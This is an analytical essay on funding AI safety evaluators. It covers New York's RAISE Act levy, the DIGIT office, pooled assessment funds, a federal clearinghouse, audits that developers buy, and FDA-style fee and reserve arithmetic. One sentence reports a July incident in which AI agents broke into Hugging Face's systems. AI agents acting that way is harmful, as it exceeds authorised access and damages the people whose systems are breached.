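A company owes a share if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that trains such a model therefore has to pay if a large company owns it, while a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells little does not. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

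Each developer must file a statement naming its owners, offices and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay its share of the levy. A company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed and paid. This ban is a stronger threat than the fines. The fine for failing to file can be $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the levy covers. The penalty for late payment can equal the amount owed.

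"Pro rata" means in proportion, but section 1428 does not specify in proportion to what. Suppose the new office cost $10 million a year, and five companies earned 40, 30, 20, 7 and 3 percent of the industry's revenue. If the department split the cost in proportion to revenue, the largest company would pay $4 million and the smallest $300,000. If it charged equal shares, each would pay $2 million, and the smallest company's bill would be almost seven times as high. The department could also use sales in New York, computing power or the number of models, and each choice would favor a different company. The office could settle the matter through its power to write rules, but it would then have to defend its choice in court with little in the statute to support it. The European Commission lost a case of this kind over its fee on online platforms.

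The charge covers "all direct and indirect costs" of administering the act, and section 1428 sets no maximum. The department can therefore collect more when the office gets more work, whereas UK AISI's managers had to wait for ministers to change a fixed budget. Companies will have reason to dispute the indirect costs, such as the office's share of the department's rent and legal staff.

The office mostly handles paperwork. It collects and reviews reports of serious safety incidents, which it can pass to the attorney general or other agencies. It also collects the summaries that large developers must send, usually every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. It can write rules, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report with anonymized information about incidents. None of the duties in the act's reporting and rulemaking sections involves testing a model. The levy's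 record will therefore be of limited use in judging how industry money affects a tester, because an evaluator that publishes bad results about a named product has much more to fear from the companies that fund it.

### How the office is being set up

In February 2026 the department's acting superintendent described the planned Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) as "a stand-alone office supported by" the department (Asrow 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). The role she described covers digital safety and technology broadly and extends beyond the RAISE Act. Developers owe only the cost of administering the act, so the office will have to separate that cost from its other costs, much as the FDA does by tracking its reviewers' hours.

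The office got its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, a little over three months before enforcement begins. Gilman had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A registration portal opened in November. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, and large developers must register by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

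New York has assigned model testing to a different body with different funding. On November 10, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system. More than 80 researchers from across the state will test advanced systems and study AI safety using the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private project, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The center began with a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate, and $25 million from the state, the Office of Governor Hochul (2026) announced. Secunda also chairs Empire AI's board.

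The center does not need the developers' levy, so a company cannot punish it by refusing to pay. But its $55 million in starting money will run out, while the levy is collected every year. New York has given the office that reads reports a steadier income than the researchers who will do the testing.

The levy could also disappear with the rest of the act. Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, as Spangler recounted, and the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI development for three years. If a court or Congress removed the act's obligations, the state would have no administrative costs to charge developers for.

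State legislators are trying to extend the act with a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, introduced at the end of October. It would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). This would bring in companies with nothing on sale, and if the levy used the same definition, more companies would share the cost. DIGIT could also limit the computing power that a developer used for training and automated research. Companies would then be paying for an office able to slow down their main business, which would give them a stronger motive to influence who ran it.

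The bill would require state-licensed "frontier examiners" to check companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as the companies' researchers. He complained that outside researchers got limited information and only a few days to review a July incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company. Proper access would help examiners, but their independence would also depend on who hired and paid them.

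### Proposals to pool developers' money

Several proposals would use industry money to pay for testing itself. They differ in who holds the money and who chooses the tester.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and charities could contribute too. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors so that none depended on a contract with the company it was testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would recruit the first members and provide the first money.

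At this rate, a top company with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would pay between $10 million and $50 million a year. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Raising $84 million, the Institute for Progress's estimate for a fully staffed US center, would take $168 billion of eligible spending, which a few of the largest companies could reach combined.

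Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge, however. Companies publish their total, which includes warehouses and offices, so they would have to work out how much went to general-purpose AI. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company has little capital spending of its own, so it would pay far less than a rival that builds data centers, even if their models were equally powerful.

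Koivula and Tlaie also want eligibility rules for assessors, a protected way to report interference, and a limit on how long one assessor may work with the same company. These rules address pressures that would remain under a pooled fund, such as an assessor's hope of a job at the company or a former employee's remaining shares. Their plan is weaker on continuity. Membership would be voluntary, so companies could leave together if the assessors became too critical. The association that started the fund would also represent the companies paying for it.

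The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a larger federal role. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, set minimum standards for them and assign them to audits. Developers would fund the system through an opt-in fee. The proposal says AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that companies select. This overlooks the work of UK AISI and the US center, but it is a fair criticism of much private testing.

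The Federation prefers private auditors partly because of two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, which it thinks have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Under *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. The argument is strongest for the testing, since a president cannot dismiss a private auditor. But officials would still run the clearinghouse and could decide which auditors to accredit and which one to send to a favored company. Because the fee is optional, a developer expecting a tough audit could also decline to take part.

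A nonprofit foundation could also accept private gifts to support NIST, as the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act, introduced in Congress in 2024, proposed. The foundation could help the US center pay for equipment or visiting researchers without waiting for an appropriation. But donors can stop giving at any time and can usually choose the project, so an AI developer could fund a new chemistry benchmark and decline to fund a study of how its own product is misused. Refusing gifts from companies that the center tests would reduce this risk, though the foundation would then lose the donors with the most obvious interest in the subject.

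### Audits that developers buy

A company usually chooses its own financial auditor, pays it directly and can replace it later. An AI developer could buy a safety audit in the same way. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. If they hire their auditors this way, the auditors' customers will be the firms with the most to lose from a bad report.

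Koivula and Tlaie point to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. The case shows how badly a paid auditor can fail, but one case cannot show how often this happens. They also cite research that found a bias in financial auditing toward conclusions that suit management.

A pooled fund could charge the developer the same amount, but the developer could not replace an assessor that found too many problems, and the assessor would not gain future work by finding few. An assessor that wanted more assignments would have to please the fund instead.

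Company-bought audits have an advantage in continuity because a legal requirement creates demand every year, and no legislature has to appropriate the money. A federal government shutdown would not stop a private firm from working. The immediate problem may be a shortage of qualified auditors. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not yet exist. If that profession's first customers were a handful of AI companies, they would have a good deal of influence over it.

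Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the proposed federal FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argued that oversight would begin too late without records made as events happen and independent verification. Licensing auditors, as the draft Great American AI Act proposes, can keep out incompetent firms, and the threat of losing a license can discourage dishonest ones. But a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed firm. To guard against that, the US center could choose the auditor or have its own staff repeat a sample of audits.

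| Arrangement | Who pays | Who holds the money | Who picks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's levy | Large developers, by law | Department of Financial Services | Nobody, since the levy does not fund testing |
| AI Assessment Fund | Developers that join, and donors | An independent nonprofit | The fund |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | A federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse |
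| Foundation for NIST | Private donors | The foundation | NIST, for tests by its own center |
| Audit bought by a developer | The developer | No common pot | The developer |

### Charging for a body that costs $84 million a year

The following example uses invented companies to compare three ways of funding a public evaluation body that costs $84 million a year.

If the body charges a fee for each test and developers request 40 tests a year, it must charge $2.1 million per test to cover its costs. If they request only 25, it collects $52.5 million and is $31.5 million short. At $350,000 per technical employee, that shortfall equals the cost of 90 employees. The body would save little by doing fewer tests, because it still needs most of its staff.

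The body could raise the price to $3.36 million, which would cover its costs if all 25 requests still came. But a 60 percent increase would probably lead some developers to skip testing, and the body would have to raise the price again. A slowdown in AI development, which executives of several companies called for in September 2026, would also cut the body's income, even though evaluators might need that time to study the most powerful models.

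A fee also raises no money for tests that no developer requests. If ten of the 40 tests assessed Chinese models whose developers had never approached the body, the other 30 would have to cover the whole budget at $2.8 million each. American companies would then be paying for reports on their competitors, and might reasonably object.

A levy avoids these swings because the five companies together owe $84 million no matter how many tests they request. In the table, each company's bill is proportional to its revenue. The last column shows the bills if company A leaves and the other four have to cover its share.

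| Company | Share of revenue | Annual bill | Bill if A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $33.6M | None |
| B | 30% | $25.2M | $42.0M |
| C | 20% | $16.8M | $28.0M |
| D | 7% | $5.9M | $9.8M |
| E | 3% | $2.5M | $4.2M |

If A refuses to pay, the body has $50.4 million to spend until it collects the debt. After a two-year court case, it would be short $67.2 million. The body might win, but it would have had to dismiss staff in the meantime.

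If A leaves lawfully, perhaps by withdrawing its products from the country, it no longer owes anything and the others' bills rise by two-thirds. B would then pay half of the body's budget and would have a strong reason to sue or lobby for a lower charge. A's executives may never need to threaten to leave, because the body's director can do the same arithmetic and might think about it before publishing a harsh report on A's newest model.

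A legislature could limit any company's share to 25 percent. A and B would each pay $21 million, and the other three would pay the same as before. The five companies would pay $67.2 million in total, and taxpayers would have to provide the remaining $16.8 million. The cap would reduce dependence on the largest company, but it would also give the two richest companies a discount.

As with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the money also arrives only if the body's own leaders ask for it.

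In the third arrangement, Congress appropriates $42 million, the five companies pay $42 million in the same proportions, and the body keeps a reserve of $84 million, a full year's budget. If A refuses to pay, the body loses $16.8 million, a fifth of its budget instead of two-fifths, and the reserve could cover the loss for five years.

A 43-day funding lapse like the one in 2025 would interrupt about $4.9 million of the appropriation. The levy would continue and the reserve would fill the gap, leaving about $79.1 million in the reserve. For this to work, Congress would have to let the body use the reserve for work that the appropriation normally supports, or the body could repeat the national parks' mistake. Congress would also have to let the body collect and spend the levy during a lapse, or all of its work might stop despite its holding a year's funding.

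Suppose Congress then halves the appropriation to $21 million. The remaining reserve could cover the cut for about three years and nine months, giving the body time to find other money or shrink gradually. If the law allowed, the body could also raise the levy by half to $63 million, which would increase A's annual bill from $16.8 million to $25.2 million.

Building the reserve would take ten years if the companies paid an extra $8.4 million a year, and Congress might see a large unspent balance as a reason to cut the appropriation. A ten-week reserve, the minimum for the FDA's drug program, would cost $16.2 million. It would cover the 43-day lapse even if both sources of money stopped, but it would make up for the halved appropriation for only about nine months.

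Copying the FDA's rule, which allows fees only when public funding meets a minimum, could be a mistake for a levy on AI developers. Drug companies defend the appropriation because they want reviews, but AI companies that get nothing in return for a levy would have a reason to lobby for a deep cut, which would also cancel their bills. In the example, halving the appropriation would leave the body with $21 million a year, and a full reserve would cover the missing $63 million a year for only 16 months. A safer rule would continue the levy after a cut and require Congress to vote openly on any reduction in the public share.

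### How AI testing differs from drug review

The FDA spreads its drug fees over thousands of products, while company A would provide 40 percent of an AI tester's levy. This weakens the case for industry money, because even if the payments were pooled, everyone would know how much the tester depended on company A. It also strengthens the case for a cap on each company's share, a reserve and some public funding. With only five invoices to send, the levy would be cheap to administer, but each invoice would be large enough to justify hiring lawyers to dispute it.

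AI developers can also refuse to submit a model. A drug company must apply to the FDA to sell a new drug in the United States, so it has to pay the $4.6 million fee to enter the market. Charging $2.1 million for a test that a developer can skip would discourage the cooperation that evaluation bodies depend on. A levy therefore suits voluntary access better than a fee for each test. A company that has paid its levy can submit another model without an extra fee, though doing so still takes staff time and may lead to a bad report. A levy would not oblige the company to provide access, and the body might still soften its reports so that companies keep submitting models. Only a legal right of access would remove that problem.

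Anyone can also download a model whose weights have been published, and its developer may be abroad and beyond the reach of an American levy. By contrast, a drug on sale in the United States has a company that applied to sell it and can be charged. To test the open models that criminals can use without supervision, evaluators will therefore need public money or a levy broad enough to cover models from developers who don't pay it.

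Industry money is less dangerous to a tester that does not approve products for sale, because companies cannot buy approval from it and a deadline cannot force it to approve a product. A developer may still want a favorable report for publicity, or want to delay an unfavorable one. But companies also have less reason to support such a tester. A shutdown at the FDA holds up the products of the companies it regulates, whereas AI developers could still release on schedule during a shutdown at the US center. An AI tester should therefore expect weaker support from its payers when Congress considers cutting its budget.

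That would change if the law made developers wait for a test result before releasing a model. They would pay more willingly and defend the tester during a funding lapse. They would also press it for quick decisions, as the FDA accepted in return for its fees. The safety record of drugs approved close to a deadline is a reason for caution about that arrangement.

Developers replace their models within months, so a long delay does more damage to AI testing than to most drug reviews. A drug that the FDA approves six months late will probably still be on sale ten years later, but an evaluation finished six months late may describe a model that few people still use. This is a reason to give evaluators steady funding and a reserve, so they can start work as soon as a model arrives. Fast releases also make negotiated deadlines riskier, because a hurried team is likely to drop its slowest tests.

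The industry also changes too quickly for a five-year agreement on fees. A company with 3 percent of the industry's revenue one year might have 20 percent two years later, and a fixed schedule would leave it paying far too little. The body should recalculate each company's share every year from the latest accounts. Its total budget also needs to grow when developers release more models, but if it could raise the levy without limit, its managers would have little reason to control costs. A legislature could set a ceiling on the levy and require a public vote to exceed it.
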